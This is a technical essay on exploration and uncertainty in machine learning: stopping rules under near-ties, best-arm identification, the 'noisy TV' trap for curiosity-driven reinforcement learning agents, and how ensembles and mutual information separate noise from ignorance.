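Mistakes near that point also reduce accuracy very little. If a member places the boundary a distance d too high, it gives the less likely label for a share d of dial positions. Within that range, at a distance u from the true boundary, its answer is right with probability ½ − u instead of ½ + u, a loss of 2u. Adding up these losses from 0 to d gives a total loss in accuracy of d². With d = 0.01, the member votes differently from the best classifier on 1% of inputs, but its accuracy is only 0.01 percentage points lower.

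The A² algorithm of Balcan and colleagues can stop while its remaining hypotheses still vote differently. It computes confidence limits on each hypothesis's error and removes a hypothesis only when its lower limit is above another's upper limit. It then multiplies the size of the region of disagreement by the remaining uncertainty about the best error achievable there, and stops when the product is at most ε. Ishibashi and Hino (2021), in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, consider disagreement-based learning hard to apply in practice and propose stopping when another label would barely change the expected error.

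### Naming the best of two equal levers

The problem is most severe when an agent has to name the best option. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) analyses the standard version of this task. The agent pulls levers with unknown mean payoffs until it decides to stop, then names the lever it considers best. Its chance of being wrong must be at most δ, whatever the means are. It should also use as few pulls as possible on average.

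Suppose there are two levers with equal means and Gaussian noise of variance s². The agent names at least one of them no more than half the time; call that lever A. Now imagine a second machine on which A's mean is higher by e and nothing else differs. On that machine the agent must name A with probability at least 1 − δ. Only pulls of A can show which machine it has. A standard inequality, which Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, uses for his own bounds, then gives

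(expected pulls of A) × e²/(2s²) ≥ kl(½, 1 − δ).

The factor e²/(2s²) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between A's payoffs on the two machines. The right-hand side is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 1 − δ, which is 0.83 nats for δ = 5%. With s = 1, the agent needs at least 166 pulls of A on average if e is 0.1, 16,600 if e is 0.01, and 1.66 million if e is 0.001. These are all lower limits on the same number, the expected pulls of A when the levers are tied. Since e can be as small as we like, that number is infinite.

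The result holds even if either lever counts as a correct answer in a tie, because the agent must still be right on every machine where the levers differ slightly. If the agent knows in advance how many levers share the top mean, it can rule out the machines that differ only slightly from a tie. Truong proves a finite bound for that case, but agents rarely have this knowledge.

Before the first pull, an agent's expected wait for the vote to settle can be infinite even if its prior gives exact ties probability zero, as a flat prior over the gap does. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (2020) points out that the posterior probability of an option being best is a martingale, meaning that the agent's expectation of its future value equals its present value. A martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges, so under a prior that excludes ties the agent can be sure that the vote will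 eventually settle. But the required number of pulls grows as 1/gap², and near-ties make the average of 1/gap² infinite over a flat prior that reaches down to zero.

Ties also affect agents that never stop to name a winner. Thompson sampling draws one model from the posterior at each step and follows its vote. Kalvit and Zeevi simulated 20,000 runs of 10,000 pulls each on two identical levers. Thompson sampling pulled the first lever almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. UCB1, which chooses the lever with the highest optimistic estimate, usually divided its pulls about evenly.

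The lopsided runs don't lower the expected payoff, since the levers are identical, but they can mislead anyone who later uses the data to test whether the levers differ. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) proves that widening the posterior makes each of two tied best levers' share of pulls converge to one half.

### Accepting any option that is good enough

The wait becomes finite if the agent may name any lever whose mean is within ε of the best. It can pull each lever n times and name the one with the higher average. If the true gap is below ε, either answer is acceptable. If the gap is ε or more, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5% once n reaches 5.4s²/ε². With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 541 pulls of each lever, even if the levers are exactly tied. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) also obtains a finite bound, of order log(1/Δ₀)/Δ₀², when it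 averages over a prior and uses a cut-off Δ₀ for small gaps.

Letting committee members vote "either" when they consider two options nearly equal only moves the split to a different threshold. If members vote "either" when they put the probability of green between 0.45 and 0.55, and the true probability is exactly 0.55, they will stay split between "either" and "green".

It works better to let each member vote for every option it would accept. Suppose a member accepts a bet on any colour to which it gives a probability of at least 0.45, and the agent stops when at least 97.5% of members accept the same colour. In the Gaussian approximation, this happens within 385 pulls whatever the true probability is, because by then nearly all members accept the colour that has come up more often. The drawback is that the agent may bet on a colour with a 45% chance of winning when the other has 55%.

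When the options are this close, a split vote is no reason to collect more data. Resolving a gap one tenth as large takes 100 times as many pulls and improves each later choice by one tenth as much. A very large number of later choices could justify a smaller tolerance, except in an exact tie, where more pulls gain nothing. Value-of-information rules make this kind of comparison between the extra pulls and the total gain.

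### Options that are equal only on average

The argument holds only if "nearly equal" covers everything the agent cares about. Suppose lever A always pays 5, while lever B pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both average 5, so the votes may split arbitrarily even though every member knows these probabilities. If a payoff of 0 would ruin the agent, A is clearly better. More data wouldn't help, since the members already agree about the distributions. They have to vote using a score that counts the damage from each lever's worst outcome.

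Now suppose half the members predict a reward of 10 from A and 0 from B, and the other half predict the reverse. Averaged over the committee, both levers are worth 5, and the votes are split evenly, just as in a tie. But by each member's estimates, the wrong choice would give 10 less than the right one, and one pull would show which half is right. If the agent can spare that pull, it should keep looking. The acceptance rule keeps it looking as long as each member compares the options using its own estimates, because half the members then reject A and the other half reject B. A tolerance on the committee's averaged values would have let the agent stop at once.

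Rare disasters make the levers harder to compare. Suppose A pays 5 every time, and B pays 6 except for one pull in a thousand, when it costs 994. Both levers again average exactly 5. After 385 pulls of B, there is a 68% chance that the agent has seen no disaster, in which case B looks better by 1 point. The rare loss gives B's payoffs a variance of about 1,000, so meeting the earlier standard, a tolerance of 0.1 with a 5% chance of error, would take about 270,000 pulls of B. The tolerance keeps that number finite, but the agent would still go through about 270 disasters.

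## What happens to an agent that seeks out disagreement?

An agent that seeks out disagreement usually explores well, because its models disagree most about places where it has little data. But if its surroundings contain a source of randomness that the models fail to average out, the agent can spend nearly all its time there. It then never collects the data that would settle its models' other disagreements, and if it has to wait for its models to agree before acting, it never acts.

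Most agents of this kind come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Rewards can be very rare, as in a maze where the only one may be at the exit. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own models, to guide the agent to where it has something to learn.

### The noisy TV

The earliest version rewarded prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022). The agent's model predicts the next observation, and the agent's reward grows with the error in that prediction. The errors should be large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the model learns.

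The weakness came to light the same year. If an outcome is random, the prediction error never goes away, so the agent keeps coming back to it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that watches static on a television because it can never predict the next picture. Schmidhuber himself proposed rewarding a fall in the error instead, an idea now known as learning progress.

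### Why the error never runs out

A model's expected squared error has three parts, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier draft of the same work:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the true mean and the model's average prediction over all the datasets it might have trained on. Variance is how much the prediction depends on which of those datasets the model got. A curious agent should look for large variance, since more data reduce it, but the agent observes only the total error.

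The lamp's brightness varies with variance 1. After n pulls, a model that predicts the average so far has no bias and a variance of 1/n, so its expected squared error is 1 + 1/n. An agent rewarded by this error earns at least 1 per pull on average, however long it plays. Suppose the agent already knows the lamp well and can also explore a room where the error starts at 10 and halves with each visit. The first four visits earn 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, but the fifth would earn only 0.625, so an agent that maximises its reward makes four visits, then returns to the lamp and stays there. It would never visit a room where the error starts at 0.9, however much it could learn there.

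Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that better learning would not help. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on, and the agent's buttons set the digit shown while a fair coin sets the colour. The agent knows from the start how the digit and colour are set.

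The reward for an observation is its surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent's forecast gave it. The first observation gives 2 bits on average whichever option the agent picks. After that, a dark display gives no reward, while a live one gives 1 bit per reading because the agent can't predict the coin. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward skips the inspection, however much the agent discounts later rewards. The agent can learn nothing from the display, and listening for the alarm can't replace the inspection because silence never rules out a later ring.

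Empowerment is the influence of an agent's actions on what it will observe. If the agent is rewarded for empowerment, it also skips the inspection, because only the live display responds to the buttons.

### The remote control

An agent can avoid being drawn to TV static by predicting only what it can affect. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and others trained a network to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent had taken between them. They measured prediction error only in the features the network learned. Static doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the network doesn't need features that represent it.

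In 2018 Yuri Burda and others gave an agent in a maze a remote control for a TV. The agent could change the picture but couldn't predict what would appear. The method that ignored static on a wall was vulnerable to this noise because the agent's actions affected the picture.

Burda and others responded with random network distillation, in which one neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the agent's reward. The method doesn't predict the future, and the correct output for a given observation never changes, so the target contains no noise. The error is large only for observations unlike those in the second network's training data.

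The flaw is that a TV can keep showing pictures the agent has never seen. How much this matters depends on the input to the networks. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests random network distillation on a 30 × 30 grid in which one half shows random pixels. The networks receive the agent's position in one test and the pixels in the other. An agent can become familiar with every position in the noisy half, but not with every pattern of pixels.

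### Rewarding disagreement instead of error

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the error with disagreement between models, an idea they took from query by committee. Their agent has five neural networks, each with its own random start and its own random resample of the agent's experience. Each network predicts the next observation from the current observation x and the action a. The reward is the variance of the predictions:

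r = (1/k) × Σ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fᵢ is the prediction of network i, f̄ is the average prediction and k is the number of networks.

The reward for an action doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so the agent can calculate the reward before acting. This speeds up learning on real hardware. After 700 practice interactions, a robot arm trained this way touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error.

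Rewarding disagreement should also protect the agent from noise. With enough data, all five networks should converge on the mean of a random outcome, as the models of the lamp do, so the reward disappears even though every prediction is still wrong.

The ensemble's variance for the lamp is 1/n after n pulls, so the rewards for disagreement over the first 10,000 pulls add up to about 9.8, while rewards for prediction error would add up to about 10,010. The disagreement agent therefore soon gets more reward from exploring elsewhere than from watching the lamp.

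Pathak and colleagues tested the argument in three settings with randomness. The first used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, and a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. The second was a 3D maze with a reward at the goal. The prediction-error agent and the disagreement agent did about equally well in the plain maze, but the disagreement agent did better when the maze contained a TV with a remote control. The third was a set of Atari video games that repeated the agent's previous action half the time instead of carrying out the new one. The disagreement agent did better than earlier methods in these games.

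These are fairly easy tests of the noisy-TV problem. In the MNIST task, no agent chooses what to look at, and the model always starts from a 0 or a 1, so it sees many outcomes for the same kind of input and can average them. In the Atari games, the randomness occurs whatever the agent does, so the agent can't seek it out. The agent can switch on the noise only in the maze, and there the reward at the goal also draws it away from the TV.

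The argument about the mean also fails for networks that memorise noise instead of averaging it out. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ensemble uncertainty estimates typically reflect both noise and ignorance.

### When the ensemble fails too

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the remedies in harder settings, where the agent could always switch on the noise itself. They started with four-room and six-room layouts in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. One action only replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random integers. They counted how many different states each agent visited.

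Without the TV, all the curious agents explored more than an agent with no intrinsic reward. With the TV, the agent rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer states and random network distillation also did poorly, but the ensemble kept its advantage.

The next tests used two video games, Mario and Space Invaders, and rewarded the agents only for curiosity. The agents had an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random CIFAR-10 picture, converted to grey and tiled to fill the screen. This time the ensemble failed, as did random network distillation, prediction error and the 2017 feature-based method. Random network distillation and the 2017 method had been among the better explorers when the extra action was not available.

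In Mario, the ensemble did considerably worse when the TV showed uniform noise, with every pixel drawn at random from 0 to 255, than when it showed photographs.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's estimate of its ignorance becomes unreliable when the trap contains many novel states. The models predict the next frame from the current one. If the agent presses the TV button twice, the second prediction starts from a random picture unlike anything in the training data. As with the camera that records new static at every reading, no situation repeats often enough for the models to learn to predict the mean.

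A simulation in the same paper supports this reading. The input had only one dimension, so the networks saw the same region repeatedly. The ensemble's disagreement fell both where the outcome followed a smooth curve and where it was pure noise.

The number of novel states can't be the whole explanation, though. The ensemble method still worked in MiniGrid, even though half of a standard observation there is about 70 numbers, and 70 random numbers also make far more pictures than any agent could see. The networks may have disagreed less about unfamiliar grids than about unfamiliar photographs. The MiniGrid agents also earned ordinary rewards for the task, which gave them another reason to leave the TV alone.

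### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs only one network. It has two outputs, a predicted mean and a predicted variance for the next observation. The agent's reward is its squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. For a single number y, with predicted mean m and predicted variance v,

reward = (y − m)² − η × v

If the network has learned that the TV is unpredictable, it predicts a large variance there, and subtracting that variance cancels the large error. The weight η sets how much of the variance the agent subtracts.

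The network learns both outputs by minimising

(y − m)² / v + λ × log v

A larger predicted variance v makes the first term smaller, so the network can reduce the loss from its errors by predicting that the outcome is noisy. The second term penalizes a large v, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. For a fixed average squared error, the loss is lowest when v equals that error divided by λ. The predicted variance therefore matches the real error when λ = 1, but is ten times too large when λ = 0.1 and ten times too small when λ = 10.

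Once the network has learned the mean, the average reward for watching noise of variance s² is therefore s² × (1 − η/λ). It is zero if η and λ are equal, negative if η is larger and positive if η is smaller.

In tests, the method explored almost as well in MiniGrid with the TV as without it. In Mario and Space Invaders, it was the only method that did well with the TV, whether the TV showed photographs or, in Mario, uniform noise. Without the TV, it performed about as well in both games as an agent rewarded for pixel prediction error. Its Mario score with uniform noise fell somewhat late in training, but other curious agents eventually declined in that game too, probably because places they had already explored no longer gave them any reward.

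The results depend on the settings, especially in MiniGrid. The table shows how many novel states one copy of the agent visited under each setting, ordered by how much noise the setting should subtract.

| η | λ | Noise subtracted in theory | Novel states without TV | Novel states with TV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 times | 115 | 107 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 times | 100 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 times | 100 | 70 |
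| 1 | 1 | exactly once | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | one tenth | 44 | 3 |

With the setting that should cancel the noise exactly, the count falls from 85 states to 5. In MiniGrid, the method works only when it subtracts several times the amount that should cancel the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which they say make the network less likely to predict a large variance.

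Clipping may also contribute. In the MiniGrid experiments, the reward is clipped at zero, so the agent gains when a random error is larger than predicted and loses nothing when it is smaller. For a single Gaussian reading, clipping raises the average reward from zero to about 0.48 times the noise variance, even when exactly the right amount is subtracted for noise. Subtracting ten times too much hides this bias.

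Subtracting too much can in principle hurt the agent's performance, because the network also counts as variance errors it could still learn to avoid. The Mario results show some sign of this. With η = 2 and λ = 10, which should subtract only a fifth of the noise, the agent reached a distance of 1,092 without the TV, the furthest of any setting, but only 451 with it. At the three settings that should subtract all of the noise or more, it reached 598 to 725 without the TV and 641 to 814 with it. A designer who doesn't know whether the environment contains a TV can't tell which of these settings is best.

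Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that noise is not guaranteed to separate cleanly from the rest of the error, and that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. An exploring agent seeks out such inputs.

### A trap that nobody built

Noisy TVs also occur in environments where researchers didn't add them. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves or enters a maze at the side of the screen, the banks move to new random positions. The agent also can't predict when the dynamite it drops will explode.

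When Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained the 2017 feature-based agent on this game, it explored at first, then started driving in and out of the maze repeatedly while dropping dynamite. Each crossing produced new banks and explosions, which led to more prediction error. Adding a predicted variance to the same agent prevented this behavior. Most of the other methods also avoided it, although they didn't explore especially well.

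The pixel version of the variance method learned not to rob banks, so the police did not chase it and it could drive around for millions of steps. Of its five runs, two explored well, two explored extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

Outside games, an outcome can have this effect without being random. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a curious warehouse robot that keeps watching another robot because it doesn't understand what the other is trying to do. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. Physics determines how each key will move, but the movement is so hard to predict that the prediction error hardly shrinks.

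### What newer methods report

Later tests don't single out one safe method. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared seven methods in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They then measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent had visited. These are the results for five of the methods:

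| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% | 38% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33% | 13% | 60% |
| Feature-based prediction error | 91% | 13% | 86% |
| Learning progress (their own method) | 77% | 67% | 12% |

The method that Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed to resist noisy TVs had the lowest coverage of the five methods without noise, and it lost more than half of that coverage when noise was available. Its results in MiniGrid depended heavily on its settings, so different settings might have changed its results here a good deal. The ensemble lost a third of its coverage with noise but still came second, at 61%. That is within the spread of the winner's results, which varied by about 15 percentage points between runs.

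Ranking methods by their relative drop can therefore mislead, because a method that explores little has little exploration for noise to disrupt. Good performance without noise also doesn't guarantee good performance with it. Hou and colleagues found that the method with the highest score in ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score when idle actions produced random photographs.

Ensembles did better in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on three MiniGrid tasks with a TV that responded to their actions. Two methods based on ensemble disagreement, CIG itself and Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues), kept completing the tasks throughout training. Methods without an ensemble, including random network distillation, fell to almost no successes. Without the TV, one of these methods had completed about twice as many episodes as CIG on the hardest task.

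CIG changes the disagreement reward in two ways. It subtracts the disagreement that earlier steps of a planned route would already resolve, so the agent doesn't collect the full reward fifteen times for probing the same gap. It also adds an estimate of the noise to the disagreement before taking a logarithm, so small disagreements earn almost no reward. The noise estimate is a single number for the whole environment, so the agent can't use it to locate the TV. Most of the protection against the TV must therefore come from the ensemble, which fits with Plan2Explore's success in the same tests.

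*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports no harm from a noisy TV. The agent learns features for recognising which later states come from the same trajectory as the current one, and it is rewarded for reaching states whose futures those features predict badly. Fresh noise at every step doesn't help with this recognition, so the features should leave it out. In a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region, the agent still visited every state.

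That is encouraging, but Mohamed and colleagues show no results for a rival method in the same grid, so it is unclear whether this TV would have trapped any agent. The noise also stays in one region, which the agent can walk past. The 2017 method also used features meant to leave out useless noise, and it failed only when the agent could use the remote control.

Researchers still use disagreement as a reward, for example in *InDRiVE* (2025), which trains models for autonomous driving. A convincing test of such an agent would let it trigger the noise with its own actions, use pictures as varied as those it will meet in practice, and include an agent rewarded only for prediction error, to confirm that the noise can trap it. The test should also record the ensemble's disagreement at the noisy TV as data accumulate. The agent will eventually leave if this disagreement falls towards zero, but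 will stay if it levels off above the reward available elsewhere.

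## Can a model's own uncertainty estimates separate noise from ignorance?

An ensemble's uncertainty estimates can separate noise from ignorance if each model accurately predicts how random the outcome is and the ensemble includes the hypotheses that are still plausible. An ideal Bayesian agent meets these conditions as long as the true model is among its hypotheses. Neural networks meet them only roughly, and their estimates are least reliable where the agent has little data.

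### Computing the expected information gain

Most of the disagreement agents described so far compare mean predictions. The standard method for separating noise from ignorance instead has each model output a full distribution. It measures ignorance as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the models' average entropy, which is the mutual information from the basic decomposition.

For example, three equally weighted models of the lamp might give red probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The individual predictions have entropies of 0.72, 1 and 0.72 bits, which average 0.815. The score is the difference, 0.185 bits.

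The agent could also calculate directly how much it should learn from a pull. With three equally probable models, its uncertainty about which is true is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If the lamp shows red, Bayes' rule changes the models' probabilities to 13%, 33% and 53%, and the uncertainty falls to 1.400 bits. Green gives the same probabilities in reverse order, so the agent gains 0.185 bits either way.

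The two results match because of Bayes' rule, which can be written as

w(m | y) / w(m) = p(y | m) / p(y),

where w(m) is the weight of model m before outcome y, w(m | y) is its weight afterwards, and p(y) is the averaged prediction. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over models and outcomes. The left side becomes the expected fall in uncertainty about the models, and the right side becomes the entropy of the average minus the average entropy.

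The right side is much easier to compute. Caron and colleagues point out that it needs only the predictions the ensemble already makes, whereas the left side requires a new posterior for every possible outcome. An agent can therefore use the right side to plan a route through the places where it expects to learn most.

### Seeking surprise or seeking information

The total entropy and the mutual information correspond to two kinds of ideal "knowledge-seeking" agent, which have no task and get reward only from what they observe. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compares the two kinds using software of the same name, which runs simplified versions of idealised agents in small simulated worlds.

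The surprise-seeking agent's reward is the surprise of each observation, −log₂ p, so its expected reward under its own predictions is the total entropy. The information-seeking agent's reward is the fall in the entropy of its posterior, so its expected reward is the mutual information.

A surprising observation can leave an agent less certain than before. Suppose a lamp shows either red or green, and an agent gives 90% to the hypothesis that it shows red with probability 0.9 and 10% to the hypothesis that this probability is 0.1. The agent then expects green with probability 0.18, so an agent rewarded for surprise would receive 2.5 bits for seeing it. But green also moves the posterior to 50–50, which raises its entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so an agent rewarded for gaining information would lose 0.53 bits. Red lowers the entropy to 0.10 bits. Averaged over both colours, an observation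 reduces entropy by 0.21 bits, and this average reduction can never be negative.

If all the models are deterministic, each has zero entropy and the two agents expect the same reward. If the models include noise, the surprise-seeker is also rewarded for the average within-model entropy, which more data does not remove.

Aslanides built a demonstration of this, called "Hooked on noise". In a 10 × 10 maze, a tile next to the agents' starting point showed random symbols from a large alphabet, so each symbol was less probable than anything the agents expected to see elsewhere. The surprise-seeking agent and a variant whose reward was −p watched the tile and stopped exploring. The information-seeking agent explored the maze normally.

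If such a tile had 1,024 equally likely symbols, the surprise-seeker would earn 10 bits at every step. The information-seeker would earn nothing, because all its hypotheses about the maze give each symbol the same probability, so seeing a symbol doesn't change their weights.

This case is easy for the information-seeker because its hypotheses already agree about the tile. Suppose instead that it had to learn the frequencies of K symbols from scratch. After n readings, with n much larger than K, it would expect to gain about (K − 1)/(2n) nats from the next one. With 1,024 symbols, that is 0.05 nats after 10,000 readings, about 1,000 times what it would expect from a two-coloured lamp after as many readings. If a TV had more pictures than the agent could ever see, the agent would keep expecting to learn from it indefinitely, unless some of its hypotheses described the screen more compactly,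 for example as a grid of independent random pixels.

The theory predates the demonstration: in 2011, Laurent Orseau described a knowledge-seeking agent that worked only in deterministic environments. In a 2013 interview on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he explained that this agent may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. To fix this, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the information-seeking agent in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013). They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions leading to traps it couldn't escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

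Their results cover any countable set of hypotheses, including the set of all computable random environments. No computer could run the agent with that set. The agents in AIXIjs typically have 5 to 100 hypotheses, and the information-seeker's planning time can grow with the square of that number.

Aslanides also describes BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013. It normally pursues its task, but it explores for a while whenever the information it expects to gain by doing so exceeds a threshold, so noise alone can't make it start exploring.

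### What guarantees that the gain goes to zero

Caron and colleagues' proof that the information gain goes to zero relies on posterior consistency, meaning that the posterior concentrates on the true model as data accumulate. Once nearly all the weight is on one model, another observation can hardly change the posterior. In their setting, the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere.

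Consistency requires a prior that gives positive probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one. It also requires statistical tests that can tell the true model from more distant ones, with error rates that fall exponentially as data accumulate. The first condition excludes an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong. The second excludes the two tank hypotheses, where the gain from pulling the lever still goes to zero but the agent learns nothing about the tank.

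(One step of the proof needs more care. It subtracts the entropies of two posteriors that have each shrunk to a point, and with continuous parameters both entropies are minus infinity. For the lamp, the direct calculation gives the same limit of zero.)

They also derive a rate for Gaussian processes, a flexible Bayesian model of unknown functions. The gain shrinks as

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true function is. With two inputs and α = 2, halving the gain takes 8 times as much data. One of their test environments is a robotic ant with 27 position features and 8 joint torques. With 35 inputs, the same formula gives a factor of about 740,000. The rate assumes that the agent collects its data passively or at random, so an agent that chooses well might learn faster.

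The guarantee covers only noise that is the same everywhere, so Caron and colleagues ran experiments on noise that varies with the input. They first fitted an ensemble of networks to a simple curve. With constant noise, total entropy and information gain were high in the same regions, where data were missing. When they made the middle of the curve noisier, total entropy rose sharply there, but information gain stayed low because the ensemble had plenty of data.

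They then added noise to MountainCar, keeping it constant in one version and making it stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley in the other. While the car moved at random, the information gain fell towards zero in both versions. Prediction error and total entropy levelled off well above zero, and total entropy was higher when the noise varied.

Finally, agents planned with either score as their bonus, in 20 runs of 1,000 steps each. The table shows how many runs reached the top of the hill.

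| Bonus | Constant noise | Input-dependent noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total entropy | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Information gain is the better bonus here, but the noise explains only part of the difference. Even with constant noise, when both scores should be highest in similar places, the information-seeking agent succeeded in seven more runs. Planning also mattered, since agents that received the same bonuses only after each step, without planning ahead, never solved the task within 1,000 steps.

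These experiments used ensembles because exact posteriors take a lot of computation. Hou and colleagues note that methods based on information gain usually need Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks, which are hard to scale to images. In a chain of 50 states, Caron and colleagues found Gaussian processes only slightly better than an ensemble. That result is encouraging for ensembles, but a chain is far simpler than the video games in which agents using ensembles got stuck on a noisy TV.

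### Estimating the noise scale afterwards

The networks in CIG, short for conditional information gain, predict only means, so the noise estimate has to come from elsewhere. Joseph and colleagues take the errors that the ensemble's average prediction makes on its training data and use them to estimate a single noise variance, σ². The reward for a step on a planned route is

r = log(K + dσ² − R).

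K is the disagreement between the members' means, R is the part of K that earlier steps would resolve, and d is the number of quantities the members predict.

On the first step, R is zero. Subtracting the constant log(dσ²) doesn't change which action is best and leaves log(1 + K/(dσ²)). For the lamp's brightness, d is 1, σ² is s² and K is s²/n, so the reward is ln(1 + 1/n). This is twice the expected information gain from the earlier calculation.

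An error in the noise scale changes how much small disagreements count. If the noise variance is 1 and the disagreement K is 0.01, the reward is 0.01. Networks that have memorised part of their training data make unusually small errors on it, which can lower the estimated variance. If the estimate drops to 0.01, the reward for the same disagreement rises to 0.69, about 70 times its previous value.

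The noise term may matter little in practice. Joseph and colleagues left R out of the reward and compared versions with and without the noise term in a maze that a simulated ant has to explore. They found no clear difference. The maze had no TV, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether the term helps against one.

The ensemble's five members represent only five hypotheses, so the agent can gain at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits by finding out which is right, however much it has left to learn. A single observation with many dimensions could use up all of this, leaving no reward for later steps. CIG avoids the limit by condensing the disagreement at each pair of steps into one number, though the result is no longer a strict bound on the information gain. Without this change, the ant's exploration stalled early in training.

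Joseph and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that ensemble methods are immune to the noisy TV by construction. With a TV in the ant maze, CIG covered nearly as much ground as it did without one, but Plan2Explore, which trains the same kind of ensemble, covered less.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures how strongly hypotheses conflict, which is different from how little the learner knows.

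Suppose an agent has never seen the lamp and gives equal weight to every probability of red from 0 to 1. It knows as little as it could, yet the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of its uncertainty count as noise. A second agent knows that the lamp always shows the same colour, but not which one. It knows more than the first, but its mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value.

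If both agents used a waiting threshold of 0.3 bits, the first would act without pulling the lever, while the better-informed agent would wait until after its first pull.

Wimmer and colleagues mention one reply themselves: earlier researchers proposed the measure for active learning, where the goal is to choose observations that reduce uncertainty about the model. For that purpose, the figures are right. One pull tells the second agent everything and tells the first rather little. But a small gain from the next pull doesn't mean that little remains to be learned. An agent can correct for this by calculating the gain from several pulls together:

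| Belief about the lamp | Gain from one pull | Gain from ten pulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any probability from 0 to 1 | 0.28 bits | 1.23 bits |
| Always red or always green | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Over ten pulls, the less informed agent has more to gain. It is therefore safer to set a threshold on the gain from a long run of observations than on the gain from the next one, though the long-run gain is harder to compute for a large model.

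A related complaint is that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without getting wider. A belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 has a mutual information of 0.039 bits. For one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 bits, but direct calculation gives 0.043, so the change in their example is small. The change is larger near the ends of the scale, where a belief spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 gives 0.068 bits. An agent choosing what to observe might want this behaviour, because a lamp that rarely shows red is less noisy and each pull reveals more about it.

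### When the split itself is wrong

The noise estimate depends on what the agent knows. The agent that has never seen the lamp gets 0.72 bits by averaging the noise over all the lamps it considers possible. The real lamp's noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and Wimmer and colleagues stress that the estimate can be higher or lower than the true value.

The experiments used image classifiers trained on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets, with either an ensemble of ten networks or an approximate posterior around a single network. The noise in the data didn't change, but in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the noise estimate started high and fell as data accumulated. The estimate of ignorance was often low even when the networks had seen few examples and predicted badly.

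The expected gain can still be valid when the noise estimate is poor. An agent with an exact posterior calculates both terms from the same beliefs, so the first agent should expect 0.28 bits from its first pull, whatever the lamp's real noise. The expected gain becomes unreliable when the ensemble misrepresents those beliefs.

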